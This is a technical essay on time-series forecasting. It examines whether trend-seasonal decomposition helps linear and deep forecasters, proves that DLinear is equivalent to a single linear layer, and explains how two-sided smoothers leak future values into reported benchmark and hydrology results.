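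A split that neither limits a branch nor adds information mainly adds parameters, though it may still make training easier. DLinear is the simplest case. With a 96-step window and a 720-step horizon, its two linear layers have 139,680 parameters, twice as many as a single layer, but both use the same 96 values. CycleNet with a linear backbone has fewer parameters on Electricity (123,768), and 53,928 of them store weekly patterns that a 96-hour window can't contain. DecompSSM's three branches and PRISM's many forecasting networks also add parameters, so a fair test of either would compare it with an undivided network of the same size. DBLoss doesn't need this control because it adds no parameters.

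## Does decomposition add anything when the forecaster is linear?

A linear forecaster predicts each future value as a weighted sum of the values in the look-back window, plus a constant. Splitting the window with a moving average doesn't let it make any forecast it couldn't make before. The proof is short and covers DLinear, one of the most common baselines in this field. It doesn't show whether the split helps training find a better forecaster within the same set of possible forecasters.

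### How DLinear became a baseline

DLinear adds the forecasts of two linear layers, one for the input window's moving average and one for the remainder. It became a standard baseline after Zeng and colleagues (AAAI 2023) compared simple linear models with five Transformers on nine datasets. In most cases, the best linear model's MSE was 20% to 50% lower than FEDformer's, the strongest of the Transformers. For 96-step forecasts on the Electricity dataset, DLinear had an MSE of 0.140 and FEDformer had 0.193.

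The linear models took 336 past steps as input, and the Transformers took only 96. Zeng and colleagues chose these lengths because linear models underfit with short windows and Transformers tend to overfit with long ones.

Decomposition explains little of DLinear's win. The same experiments included a single linear layer with no decomposition, and its MSE matched DLinear's to three decimal places on Electricity and Traffic at all four horizons. On the ETT datasets, though, DLinear was usually better, and the gap was large at 720 steps on ETTh1, where DLinear's MSE was 0.472 and the single layer's was 0.624. If the two models can make exactly the same forecasts, that gap has to come from training.

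### The proof

The equivalence comes from Toner and Darlow (2024), in *An Analysis of Linear Time Series Forecasting Models*. Repeating the end values and averaging are both linear operations, so a fixed square matrix D turns the window x into its trend, Dx. The remainder is x − Dx. If B holds the weights for the remainder, C the weights for the trend and b the sum of the two layers' constants, DLinear's forecast is

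ŷ = B(x − Dx) + CDx + b

= Bx − BDx + CDx + b

= (B − BD + CD)x + b.

The bracket is one matrix, with a row for each future step and a column for each past step. Every DLinear model is therefore a single linear layer. For the converse, take any linear layer with weights A and set B = C = A. Then

B − BD + CD = A − AD + AD = A,

so DLinear can reproduce that layer too.

A window of three values and a three-value average make this concrete. After repeating each end value once, the averaging matrix is

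D = ⅓ × [2 1 0; 1 1 1; 0 1 2],

with semicolons between the rows. The window (3, 6, 12) has the trend (4, 7, 10) and the remainder (−1, −1, 2). Suppose the trend layer extends the line through the last two trend values, with weights (0, −1, 2), and the remainder layer repeats the last remainder, with weights (0, 0, 1). The two forecasts are 13 and 2, which add up to 15. The formula gives a single layer with weights (−1/3, 0, 4/3), and its forecast is −1 + 0 + 16 = 15. The two models agree on every other window as well.

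Using (−1/3, 0, 4/3) in both of DLinear's layers also gives 15, but with a trend forecast of 12 and a remainder forecast of 3. Adding ND to B and subtracting N(I − D) from C, where I is the identity matrix and N is any matrix of the right size, never changes the total. Training on the error of the total therefore can't determine what the trend layer should predict, so that layer's output is a poor guide to the future trend.

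With 336 inputs and 96 outputs, the split doubles the number of weights from 32,256 to 64,512 but doesn't change the set of possible forecasts. *How Many Parameters Does Forecasting Need?* (Ait Yahia, El Mahdaouy and Berrada, 2026) restates this result in a survey of small forecasters and adds that the split can still affect optimisation and implicit regularisation, which is the tendency of the training procedure to favour some solutions over others.

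The proof requires only that the split is a fixed linear operation and that the parts add up to the window. It therefore covers wavelet transforms and STL without its outlier weighting, with any number of parts. Toner and Darlow prove a similar result for FITS, which forecasts in the frequency domain, as long as it keeps all the frequencies and the window is no more than two steps shorter than the horizon.

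### Do the trained models agree?

With squared error, the training loss of a linear forecaster has no local minima worse than the global minimum. Linear algebra gives the best weights in closed form, without gradient descent, and this solution is the same with or without decomposition.

Toner and Darlow checked how close trained models come to the closed-form solution. They trained DLinear and three other linear variants on ETTh1 for 50 epochs, all with some form of per-window normalisation, using 720 hours to forecast the next 336. They then recovered each model's combined weights by feeding it simple test windows. For a linear model without normalisation, a window of zeros returns the constants, and a window with a single 1 returns the weights for that position. The four weight matrices looked nearly identical to one another and to the closed-form solution. In a longer run of 350 epochs,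 all four moved towards that solution at different speeds.

They also compared test errors on eight datasets at four horizons. The table shows some of the MSEs without instance normalisation. Exchange, which contains daily exchange rates for eight countries, has no stable cycle.

| Dataset and horizon | Closed form | Single layer | DLinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 96 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.134 |
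| Traffic, 720 | 0.450 | 0.451 | 0.450 |
| Weather, 336 | 0.235 | 0.238 | 0.235 |
| ETTh2, 336 | 0.540 | 0.455 | 0.424 |
| ETTh2, 720 | 0.900 | 0.619 | 0.664 |
| Exchange, 96 | 0.091 | 0.100 | 0.084 |
| Exchange, 720 | 1.392 | 0.717 | 0.929 |

The errors of DLinear and the single layer differed by less than 0.01 in 26 of the 32 settings. The other six were on ETTh1, ETTh2 and Exchange, which have the fewest training windows. DLinear had the lower error in 19 settings and the single layer in 8, so the split may have helped a little. But when both models used instance normalisation, DLinear had the lower error in only 8 settings and the single layer in 14. The split's small advantage probably came from handling changes in level, which instance normalisation also does.

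The closed-form solution did better than the trained models in 23 of the 32 settings. But without normalisation, it did very badly on ETTh2 and Exchange at long horizons, because it fits the training data as closely as a linear model can and the later data differ too much. Training stopped before the other models fit that closely.

The results for Exchange at 720 steps are too unstable to show which model is better. Zeng and colleagues found the opposite order, with an MSE of 0.643 for DLinear and 0.964 for the single layer. In Toner and Darlow's experiment, the single layer's MSE had a standard deviation of 0.170 between runs. The test period covers about 1,500 days, enough for only two separate 720-day forecasts. In Ait Yahia and colleagues' tests, repeating the last value gave an MSE of 0.810, lower than the 0.916 from their closed-form linear layer.

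For a linear model, careful tuning may matter more than decomposition. *Linear Regression as a Litmus Test for Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks* (2025) criticises DLinear and similar baselines as too weak, and reports that well-tuned ordinary linear regression outperforms many deep networks.

### How the split changes gradient descent

The effect of the split on plain gradient descent has an exact formula. Let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to the combined weights, A = B(I − D) + CD. By the chain rule, the gradient is G(I − D)′ for B and GD′ for C, where ′ denotes the transpose. One step with learning rate η therefore changes B by −ηG(I − D)′ and C by −ηGD′, and the combined weights change by

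−ηGP, where P = (I − D)′(I − D) + D′D.

A single layer would change by −ηG, so P accounts for the whole difference.

A perfect frequency split puts each wave entirely in one part or the other. Its matrix is symmetric (D′ = D), and applying it twice is the same as applying it once (DD = D). The first term of P is then I − 2D + DD = I − D and the second is D, so P = I. With such a split, DLinear would follow exactly the same path as a single layer that started from the same combined weights.

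A moving average separates the series imperfectly because it divides most waves between the two parts. Away from the ends of the window, P multiplies the gradient for a wave by H² + (1 − H)², where H is the moving average's frequency response at that wave's frequency. The table gives this factor for hourly data and a 25-value average.

| Period of the wave | H | Step size relative to a single layer |
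|---|---|---|
| Constant level | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 168 hours | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| 41 hours | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 24 hours | −0.04 | 1.08 |
| 17.5 hours | −0.22 | 1.53 |
| 12 hours | 0.04 | 0.92 |

The forecaster learns the daily and weekly cycles at almost the same speed as before. The speed changes most for waves of about 41 and 17.5 hours, which have no special importance in electricity or traffic data. A penalty on the squared weights of B and C would also change by a factor of 1/P, so it would penalise the response to a 41-hour wave twice as heavily.

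Decomposition has a different effect at the ends of the window. Because DLinear repeats the end values, the last value affects 13 points of the trend, with weights of 13/25, 12/25 and so on down to 1/25, which add up to 3.64. When the window is nearly flat, all its values have nearly the same gradient, so DLinear changes the weight on the last value 3.64 times as far as a single layer would. This might help with exchange rates, where repeating the last value is a hard forecast to beat, but DLinear also multiplies the change in the first value's weight by 3.64, without a similar justification.

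#### Adam and early stopping

Researchers usually train these models with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each weight's step according to the size of its recent gradients. With Adam, P no longer describes the difference, and even a perfect frequency split can change the path training takes. A split gives the remainder its own weights, and Adam enlarges their steps when their gradients are small. This has an effect like rescaling the parts, so the model can learn fast variation more quickly.

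A different training path affects the final model only if training stops before it converges. Toner and Darlow kept the weights from the epoch with the lowest validation error, as most researchers do, so their models could stop at different points. The results for FITS show that this can affect accuracy. Because of how FITS scales its Fourier transform, its constants learn at about 1/L of the normal speed, where L is the window length. On ETTh1 at 720 steps, FITS with instance normalisation had an MSE of 0.428, compared with 0.460 for the closed-form solution from the same set of forecasters. Toner and Darlow think FITS avoided overfitting a small dataset because its constants learned slowly.

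### FreqLite's learned split

*FreqLite* (2026) replaces the moving average with a learned split. It applies instance normalisation to the window, takes the Fourier transform, and multiplies each frequency component by a weight that falls smoothly from near 1 to near 0 as the frequency rises. This gives the slow band, and the fast band is everything else. Training adjusts the position and steepness of the cut-off. Each band has its own linear layer, and the model adds their forecasts. It also modifies the normalisation so that the level and spread it restores can change over the horizon.

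Once training ends, the cut-off is fixed and the bands add up to the window, so the equivalence holds. The paper acknowledges this, but argues that the split lets the model apply a different linear map to each band. A single layer can already do that. In the three-value example, one set of weights both extended the trend and repeated the remainder.

With 336-step windows, FreqLite's average MSE over the four ETT datasets and Weather was 0.3244, while DLinear's was 0.3559. A single normalised layer reached 0.3273, so most of this gap comes from instance normalisation, which DLinear lacks. FreqLite's 0.9% lead over the single layer was consistent across datasets, horizons and random seeds, with a p-value of about one in a million. The test assumes that 60 results are independent, although the seeds share the same data and the horizons overlap.

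The ablation used ETTh1, ETTm2 and Weather at 96 and 720 steps:

| Version | Average MSE |
|---|---|
| Single normalised layer | 0.3119 |
| Single layer with the modified normalisation | 0.3118 |
| Fixed moving-average split | 0.3102 |
| Frequency split, cut-off fixed at its initial value | 0.3096 |
| Full FreqLite | 0.3096 |
| Three or four bands | 0.3094 |

The split lowered the error by about 0.7%, and learning where to split did not lower it further. The set of possible forecasts is the same with or without the split, so the improvement must come from training. FreqLite's experiments ran for at most 20 epochs and halved the learning rate after each epoch, which left little time for a slowly training model to improve. In Toner and Darlow's experiments, which ran for 50 epochs with longer windows, the average MSE over the same six settings was 0.3030 for DLinear with instance normalisation,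 0.3028 for the single normalised layer and 0.2990 for the closed-form solution. These figures suggest that the split mainly speeds up training, and that training for longer or using the closed-form solution would make it unnecessary.

The split helped more on a dataset of weekly influenza-like illness in the United States, which has only 966 time steps. The single normalised layer had an average MSE of 3.675. Adding the split while leaving the modified normalisation almost inactive reduced this to 3.549, and activating the normalisation reduced it to 3.531. Most of the improvement therefore came from the split, although the paper credits the normalisation. With so few training windows, each epoch has few steps, so faster learning would help most here. A single layer with a higher learning rate might do just as well, but all the models used the same rate.

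*FreqLite* also attributes DLinear's slightly better results on Electricity to DLinear's moving-average decomposition. The more likely reason is that DLinear doesn't use instance normalisation. At 720 steps, DLinear scored 0.204 and FreqLite 0.210. Toner and Darlow's closed-form solutions, which have no decomposition, differ by the same amount, scoring 0.197 without instance normalisation and 0.203 with it.

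### Where the equivalence stops

#### Nonlinear branches and splits

If each branch has a hidden layer with a nonlinear activation, the two branches no longer combine into one matrix. But a hidden layer that takes the whole window as input can still include the decomposition in its weights. A layer with weights W applied to the trend Dx computes WDx, and a layer with weights WD computes the same thing directly from the window x. An undivided network with 1,024 hidden units can therefore compute anything that two branches with 512 each can. This argument doesn't cover branches that process the window in patches or share weights over time.

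The proof also doesn't apply when the split depends nonlinearly on the window. Empirical mode decomposition, for example, draws curves through the peaks of each window, so no fixed matrix D describes it.

#### Separate normalisation

Normalising the whole window once, before the split, leaves DLinear equivalent to a single linear layer with the same normalisation. In both models, each row of the combined weights sums to one, so raising every past value by 10 raises the forecast by 10. The constant terms are proportional to the window's standard deviation, σ(x).

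If each branch applies instance normalisation to its own part and reverses it afterwards, the combined weights still satisfy the same condition. The only change is that bσ(x) becomes cσ(Dx) + dσ(x − Dx), where c and d are the two layers' constants. The forecast can then respond separately to a noisier remainder and a steeper trend, which a single normalised layer can't do.

#### Restricted outputs

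Setting B = C = A requires that both layers can take any weights. If one layer can produce only certain shapes, as in the coarse blocks of N-HiTS, the split can affect which forecasts are possible.

Ait Yahia and colleagues measured how much such restrictions matter for linear forecasters by solving for the weights directly, with a penalty on large weights. One restricted model forecasts each hour of the day only from earlier values at that hour, using the same weights for all 24 hours. With 720 hours each of input and output, it needs 30 × 30 = 900 weights instead of 518,400. This restriction lowered MSE from 0.434 to 0.426 on ETTh1 and raised it from 0.203 to 0.206 on Electricity. On Weather, where 720 steps cover only five days, the daily version raised MSE from 0.320 to 0.348.

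Another restriction prevents the forecaster from using the faster waves in the window. On ETTh1 at 720 steps, the MSE was 0.71 when the forecaster could use only waves with periods of 48 hours or longer, and 0.51 when it could also use the daily wave. With periods down to about 6 hours, the MSE was 0.432, practically the same as with the full window.

#### Data from outside the window

The proof compares models that receive the same window. CycleNet also uses its stored cycle, c_past over the window and c_future over the horizon. With a linear backbone, its output is

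Wx + (b + c_future − Wc_past),

which is a single linear layer whose constants depend on the position in the cycle. An ordinary linear layer has the same constants for every window, so it can't match this without calendar inputs. Smoothing the whole history before cutting it into windows also brings in outside values, possibly from after the forecast date.

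## How can decomposition let future values into a forecast?

Most smoothers are two-sided, meaning they average the values before and after each point, so the trend at any point depends partly on the next few values. This is harmless when describing a finished record, but a forecasting model that takes such a trend as input receives information about the values it is supposed to predict. Its test scores can then look excellent, but the advantage disappears when the model is used to predict values that haven't been observed yet.

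### Recovering the future by subtraction

Suppose a series runs 10, 12, 14, 16, 18, 20, 22, and the forecaster knows only the first five values. A researcher computes a centred five-point average over the full series. The trend is 16 where the series is 16, and 18 where the series is 18. These numbers look harmless because they match values that the forecaster already has. But

20 = 5 × 16 − (12 + 14 + 16 + 18), and

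22 = 5 × 18 − (14 + 16 + 18 + 20).

We can calculate the next two values exactly from the last two known points of the trend. This works even when the series isn't a straight line. If the next values were 10 and 40 instead, the two averages would be 14 and 19.6, and the same subtractions would give 10 and 40.

A linear forecaster that receives both the trend and the remainder can do these calculations, because the two add up to the original values and every other step is a weighted sum. Training tends to find the right weights, since they reduce the training error to zero.

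If the average uses only known values and fills the gaps by repeating the last one, 18, the trend is 15.6 and 16.8 at the last two points. The same weights then give a forecast of 18 and 18, so a forecaster that was perfect in testing would only repeat the last value in real use.

How much leakage improves a score depends on how far ahead the smoother looks. A centred 25-point average uses values up to 12 steps ahead. If the series is independent noise with variance 1, no forecast based only on past values can have an expected MSE below 1, but the leaked trend lets a forecaster predict the next 12 values exactly. Its expected MSE would then be 0 at horizons of up to 12 steps, 0.875 at 96 steps and 0.983 at 720.

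Other smoothers use values from much further ahead. MSTL's default seasonal windows in R cover 11 days for the daily component and 15 weeks for the weekly one. In hourly data, the daily component therefore uses values from at least the next four days, a full 96-step horizon. The weekly component uses values from at least the next six weeks, longer than a 720-step horizon.

### Why dividing the data first isn't enough

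The most obvious mistake is to decompose the whole record and then divide the components into training and test sets. Gao, Du and colleagues (2021), in *Random vector functional link neural network based ensemble deep learning*, explain that the components are the outputs of convolutions (sliding weighted sums), which take in future data. Their method uses the empirical wavelet transform, which sets its frequency bands from the spectrum of the series. When the transform is applied to a whole record, later values affect both the bands and the smoothing within them. Nikseresht (2025), in *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning*, gives a proof that this transform leaks future information when applied to the full sample.

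Some researchers split the series into training and test sets first, then decompose each set separately. This keeps test values out of the training data, but Feng and colleagues point out that future values still leak, because the researchers decompose each set all at once. The test set has to contain the true values used to score the forecasts, so decomposing it whole always includes the values the model is supposed to predict. The training set leaks in the same way, so the model learns to rely on a leak that is also present in the test set.

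Decomposing each look-back window alone avoids this. So does decomposing the history up to each forecast date, which hydrologists call stepwise decomposition. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Implementing a new fully stepwise decomposition-based sampling technique*, also describe a compromise, in which the researcher decomposes the whole training set at once, then adds the test values one at a time and decomposes again after each. The test inputs then contain no future values, but the model has learned from inputs that did. According to Zhang and colleagues, models built this way perform well in the training period and poorly afterwards, as we would expect from the subtraction example.

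| How the researcher computes the components | Can test inputs contain the answer? | Do training and test inputs match? |
|---|---|---|
| Decompose the whole record, then divide it | Yes | Yes |
| Divide the record, then decompose each set | Yes | Yes |
| Decompose the training set at once, then add test values one by one | No | No |
| Decompose the history up to each forecast date throughout | No | Roughly |
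| Decompose each look-back window alone | No | Yes |

DLinear, Autoformer and most of the other deep networks in earlier sections split each window inside the model, so they don't have this problem. TimesNet is a slight exception, because it chooses periods from a whole batch of windows, and the batch may include later windows.

To check any forecasting system for leakage, one can change every value after the forecast date, rerun the whole procedure from the raw data with the trained weights fixed, and compare the forecasts. If the forecasts differ, future values have reached the inputs.

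### A 43% improvement that may come from leakage

A forecaster published in 2023 shows how large the effect of leakage may be. It decomposes the data with MSTL, forecasts each component with a single linear layer and adds up the results. On the standard benchmarks, its MSE was on average about 43% lower than the next-best result, and its MAE about 24% lower. The competitors included DLinear, Autoformer and Informer. To prevent leakage, its designers divided each dataset into training, validation and test sets before decomposing it. But they then ran MSTL on each whole set, so the components in a test window could depend on the values the model had to predict.

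Leakage may well explain much of the improvement. This is inferred from the described procedure rather than measured, but the inference is fairly strong because the model is linear. If MSTL saw only the look-back window and didn't reweight outliers, a single linear layer could make any forecast that the linear layers make together. The split could still affect training, but it usually made little difference in Toner and Darlow's experiments. A gain of 43% is hard to explain without information from outside the window.

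Some of that information could be legitimate, because components computed from months of earlier data can show that demand is about to drop for the weekend, as CycleNet's stored cycle does. But MSTL combines earlier and later values in the same components, so we can't tell from the benchmark scores how much each contributed.

The designers' other evidence doesn't rule out leakage either. They found that their model's advantage was significant under the Diebold–Mariano test, which checks whether the difference between two forecasters' errors is larger than chance would produce, but leakage would also give a consistent advantage. They then tested the model on synthetic series in which the trend's slope and the size of each seasonal cycle varied at random, and it kept its advantage as they added more seasonal components. Leakage could also explain this result, because components smoothed over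 later cycles partly reflect random changes in size that a forecaster using only past data couldn't know. Rerunning the benchmarks with MSTL applied only to data up to each forecast date would show how much of the 43% remains without leakage.

### What hydrologists measured

Hydrologists have directly compared forecasts with and without leakage. Many of their models predict only one or a few steps ahead, so the values they predict fall well inside the window of a two-sided smoother. Their usual score is the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, which is one minus the ratio of the MSE to the variance of the observations. A perfect forecast scores 1, and always predicting the mean of the observations scores 0.

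Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2015) tested six models that combined a decomposition with a forecaster of monthly streamflow. All six beat the same forecasters without decomposition in a "hindcast" experiment, where the decomposition could use later data, but did worse than them in a "forecast" experiment, where it couldn't. Leakage had reversed the conclusion about whether decomposition was worth using. Du, Zhao and Lei (2017), in *The incorrect usage of singular spectral analysis and discrete wavelet transform in hybrid models*, concluded that such models produce falsely low prediction errors because their components contain information about future values.

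In the doctoral thesis *An ensemble wavelet-based stochastic data-driven framework*, Quilty (2018) measured the effect on forecasts of daily water demand in Montreal. Two linear regression models forecast demand one day ahead, using the same wavelet filter and six levels of decomposition. One model used wavelet coefficients computed only from current and past values. The other used a two-sided version of the transform, which needs future values, and Quilty computed that model's test inputs by decomposing the training and test periods together.

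The model without leakage had an efficiency of 0.916 and the model with leakage 0.940, so leakage cut the MSE by about 29%. This understates the effect, because the model with leakage had negligible errors for most of the test period. Its forecasts failed completely only near the end of the record, where there were no more future values and the transform had to use substitutes. Without those last forecasts, its efficiency was close to 1. The errors of the model without leakage stayed within about 100 megalitres a day throughout. In practice, forecasts are always made at the end of the record, where the model with leakage failed.

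Quilty also counted 210 papers on wavelet forecasting in hydrology and water resources from 2003 to 2018, and estimated that 191 of them used the discrete wavelet transform. Quilty considers this transform unsuitable for real forecasting, partly because its output changes when new data arrive. The count doesn't show how many papers had leakage, since applying the transform to each window alone wouldn't leak future values. But researchers often decomposed the whole record first, so many of the published gains probably need to be tested again.

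### The price of using only the past

An honest decomposition is least accurate at the end of the known data, which usually matters most for the forecast. In the example, the trend at the point where the series is 18 keeps changing as new values arrive:

| Latest known value | Trend where the series is 18 | Remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 16.8 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 17.6 | 0.4 |
| 22 | 18.0 | 0 |

The series is a straight line, so the remainder of 1.2 comes entirely from the padding. Decompositions of real data can change much more. In *Two-stage variational mode decomposition and support vector regression for streamflow forecasting*, Zuo, Luo and colleagues (2020) applied VMD to 791 months of flow data from China's Wei River, then to the same data plus one more month. The two sets of components were almost identical over most of the record but completely different near the end.

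This makes training and test inputs differ if the researcher decomposes the training set all at once. Nearly all the training inputs are then accurate because they lie away from the end of the decomposed series, while every test input computed without future values comes from the end of its series and is distorted. Zuo and colleagues found that the errors in the components were spread much more widely in the test period than in the training period, and warned that a model trained on the accurate components may not work well on the distorted ones.

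Their own remedy appears to reintroduce the leak. For each test month, they extend the history, decompose it and take the last sample, whose target is the final month of the extended series. As described, the inputs come from a decomposition that already includes the target. That would explain why their VMD forecaster was nearly as accurate seven months ahead as one month ahead. Compared with the one-month score of ARIMA, a standard statistical model, its average efficiency was 139% higher at one month ahead and 132% higher at seven. A wavelet model that used only past values scored 51% lower than ARIMA at one month.

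#### Keeping only the newest value

One way to stop the components from changing is to keep only their newest values from each decomposition. Niyogi (2023), in *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning*, did this for Indian summer monsoon rainfall, using one total per year from 1871 to 2022. Moving the end of the data from 1901 to 1902 and then to 1903 visibly changed a component's earlier values. Niyogi therefore decomposed the data up to each year, kept that year's value of every component, and joined these values into new series. Later data can't change these series, and their values for any year still add up to the observed rainfall.

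In the straight-line example, this method gives a trend of 12.8, 14.8 and 16.8 where the series is 14, 16 and 18, assuming that earlier values continue the line. The trend is always 1.2 too low, but the error is the same in training and testing. With real data the error varies. The joined series may also be less smooth than an ordinary component, because neighbouring values come from different decompositions.

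Niyogi reports a score of 0.95 for the rainfall forecasts, on a measure that works like the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency. That is remarkably high for a series that, by Niyogi's analysis, has almost no autocorrelation. Only a nonlinear pattern could make such a series so predictable, so the result needs replication before anyone credits it to the decomposition.

#### One-sided smoothers and padding

A one-sided smoother avoids revisions altogether. Quilty recommends two wavelet methods of this kind, and one of them, the à trous algorithm, produces parts that add up to the original series. With the simplest filter and two levels, it works like this at the last known point of the example:

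- The average of the last two values is 17, so the fastest part is 18 − 17 = 1.
- The average of the last four values is 15, so the next part is 17 − 15 = 2.
- The remaining slow part is 15, and 1 + 2 + 15 = 18.

None of these numbers changes when the 20 arrives. The drawback is a delay, since 15 is the level of the series one and a half steps earlier. The method also needs enough earlier data to fill its averages. With the filter and six levels in Quilty's comparison, the first 820 values, more than two years of daily data, are unusable. For the Wei River, Zuo and colleagues calculated that their longest filter with four levels would make 286 of the 792 months unusable.

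Another option is to improve the padding by training a simple model to extend the series before decomposing it, as Gao and colleagues describe. In the example, extending the line to 20 and 22 would give the correct trend of 18 at the last point. The extra values are forecasts, so using them isn't leakage, but the accuracy of the trend depends on how accurate they are.

Gao and colleagues use walk-forward decomposition. They decompose a stretch of past data that can be longer than the model's input, and pass only the most recent part of each component to the model. This removes the distortion at the beginning of the stretch but can't remove the distortion at the end, because the forecaster needs the newest values.

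#### Honest results on river levels

Zhang and colleagues' water-level experiments show what decomposition can achieve without future values in the inputs. They used ten years of daily levels from three stations in China and forecast the next day's level from the past seven days. They decomposed the data with VMD or with singular spectrum analysis (SSA), which finds trends and oscillations by comparing overlapping stretches of the series. They made the forecasts with XGBoost, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees.

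They compared two stepwise methods that differ in their targets. Each component has its own model, which is trained to predict the component's next value. The older method takes these target values from a decomposition of the whole series, so later data influence them even though the inputs are computed only from past data. Zhang and colleagues' method takes each target from the decomposition that ends on the target day. The table gives the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiencies for the final two years.

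| Station | No decomposition | SSA, whole-series targets | SSA, stepwise targets | VMD, whole-series targets | VMD, stepwise targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guoyang | 0.909 | 0.894 | 0.923 | 0.859 | 0.914 |
| Chaohu | 0.838 | 0.836 | 0.862 | 0.726 | 0.935 |
| Taoxi | 0.834 | 0.797 | 0.806 | 0.755 | 0.808 |

Decomposition did worse than plain XGBoost at every station with whole-series targets. With stepwise targets, it did better at two stations and worse at Taoxi, where the water level fluctuates most strongly. The experiment doesn't measure how much leaked inputs would have raised the scores, because neither method uses them.

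The winning scores are also somewhat optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues tried 9 settings for SSA and 270 for VMD at each station and chose those with the best efficiency in the same two years as the table. The previous two years were not used to choose the settings, so they provide a check. In those years, VMD with stepwise targets also won clearly at Chaohu, by 0.945 to 0.873. At Guoyang, it only tied with plain XGBoost at 0.943, and SSA did slightly worse at 0.936. The large gain at Chaohu therefore looks real, but the small one at Guoyang may come from the choice of settings.

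### Drifting components and VMDNet's remedy

Decomposing each window separately causes another problem for methods that find their components in the data. VMD might assign the daily cycle to its second component in one window and its third in the next. A network with a separate branch for each component would then receive different kinds of variation in the same branch. Feng and colleagues call this drift, and note that short windows also make it harder to separate the components clearly.

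Their forecaster, VMDNet, decomposes each 336-hour window of electricity demand on its own, so its inputs contain nothing from after the forecast date. To deal with drift, it gives the network each component's centre frequency. A small linear layer turns this frequency into a vector, which the model adds to its representation of the component at every time step. If the second component is a daily cycle in one window and a 12-hour cycle in the next, the branch that forecasts it receives a different frequency and can adjust its forecast. A final small network combines the components' forecasts.

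The ablation on Polish demand, 336 hours ahead, suggests that the frequencies matter a good deal:

| Version | MSE |
|---|---|
| Full VMDNet | 0.231 |
| Without the centre frequencies | 0.244 |
| Without VMD | 0.249 |
| Without separate forecasting networks | 0.274 |
| Without the frequencies or separate networks | 0.287 |

The decomposition lowered the error by about 7%. The difference of 0.018 is larger than the standard deviations across runs (0.007 for the full model and 0.004 for the version without VMD). Without the centre frequencies, however, the decomposition lowered the error by only 0.005 compared with using the original series, which is within the variation between runs. The full model's extra networks may also account for part of the 7%.

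Decomposing every window takes computing time too. VMD accounts for 1.72 of the 1.85 milliseconds VMDNet takes per forecast. That is negligible for a grid operator who forecasts once an hour, but it adds up when researchers train and test on many thousands of windows. This may be one reason decomposing the whole record once remains tempting.

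## How much does accuracy improve in controlled comparisons?

Reported effects of decomposition range from an 82% cut in MSE to a slight increase. The largest cuts occur in networks without instance normalisation, which forecast badly when the level of a series drifts. In models that already normalise each window, decomposition usually changes the MSE by a few percent at most, and a different random seed can change it by almost as much.

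### Remove the season or let the network learn it?

In 2005, Zhang and Qi found in *Neural Network Forecasting for Seasonal and Trend Time Series* that networks trained on raw data captured trends and seasonal patterns poorly. Removing both beforehand greatly reduced the errors. Researchers later began to train one network on many series at once, which gives it more examples of each cycle. One such network, LSTM-MSNet (2020), was tested in two versions, one trained on deseasonalised data and the other on the original data with the seasonal components as extra inputs. Removing the season helped on data from the M4 forecasting competition, whose series come from unrelated sources. On similar series from a single application, adding the seasonal components as inputs and doing no seasonal preprocessing both worked better than removing the season.

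Ouyang, Ravier and Jabloun (2021), in *STL Decomposition of Time Series Can Benefit Forecasting Done by Statistical Methods*, tested eight forecasting methods on 332 monthly industrial series from the M3 competition. They removed the seasonal component with STL, forecast the rest and put the component back. Their score averages two error measures, each divided by the error of a simple benchmark that repeats the last seasonally adjusted value. STL improved the scores of all three statistical methods. The largest improvement, a reported 5%, was for Theta, a simple method that had done well in M3. STL worsened the scores of all five machine-learning methods by a reported 1% to 3%.

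The scores at individual horizons don't fit that summary. The table shows how much STL changed the error score of four of the methods.

| Method | 1 month | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theta | −9% | −10% | −6% | −4% | −3% |
| Support vector regression | +16% | +23% | 0% | +13% | −1% |
| Random forest | +17% | +23% | +1% | +15% | 0% |
| k-nearest neighbours | +12% | +17% | 0% | +12% | +1% |

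For the machine-learning methods, STL reduced accuracy by far more than 3% at 1, 6 and 18 months but hardly at all at 12 and 24. Because 12 and 24 months are whole years, this suggests that the software put the seasonal values back in the wrong months. If it added the last h values of the seasonal component to an h-month forecast, January's value would go to January when h is 12 or 24, but to July when h is 6 or 18. This explanation is only inferred from the pattern of errors, but if it is right, the loss of accuracy came from a coding mistake and not from STL.

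The experiment also never tested the machine-learning methods on raw data. When STL was not used, these methods received data deseasonalised by a simpler classical method, while the statistical methods handled seasonality in their own ways. The results therefore compare STL with other ways of handling seasonality. Current benchmarks use much longer records and networks that forecast hundreds of steps at once, so these older studies are mainly of historical interest.

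### What the largest gains repaired

Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers in Time Series*, report the largest gains. They trained six Transformers on ETTm2, with and without Autoformer's moving-average decomposition. On average, the decomposition cut the MSE by 53% for forecasts of 96 steps and by 82% for forecasts of 720.

In *TFDNet*, Luo, Lyu and Huang (2023) got a very different result on the same dataset. Their network, which analyses how the frequencies in a window change over time, applies instance normalisation before splitting the window with the same kind of moving average. The table gives the MSEs from both experiments. The Transformer MSEs are averages over the six models.

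| Horizon | Transformers, no decomposition | Transformers, decomposition | TFDNet, no decomposition | TFDNet, decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.572 | 0.244 | 0.159 | 0.157 |
| 192 | 0.984 | 0.327 | 0.214 | 0.213 |
| 336 | 1.624 | 0.375 | 0.266 | 0.264 |
| 720 | 3.012 | 0.541 | 0.348 | 0.345 |

Without decomposition, the Transformers' average MSE at 720 steps was about three times what one would expect from always predicting the training mean. The most likely reason is that the level of the series drifted and the networks didn't track it. A forecast that is consistently 1.57 standard deviations too high adds 1.57² = 2.47 to the MSE, which would account for the whole difference between 3.01 and 0.54.

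Autoformer's trend forecast starts from the window's mean, which corrects the level much as instance normalisation does. *TimeRecipe* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) classifies both Autoformer and Informer, two of the six Transformers, as models without instance normalisation. Decomposition probably corrected the level in this experiment, as instance normalisation would have.

The baselines were also sensitive to the number of layers and the input length. In another of Wen and colleagues' experiments, also on ETTm2, increasing the number of layers from three to six cut the MSE of Reformer, one of the Transformers, by 41%, from 0.597 to 0.353, without any decomposition. Lengthening the plain Transformer's input from 96 to 720 steps tripled its MSE, from 0.557 to 1.691, although the longer input contained everything in the shorter one.

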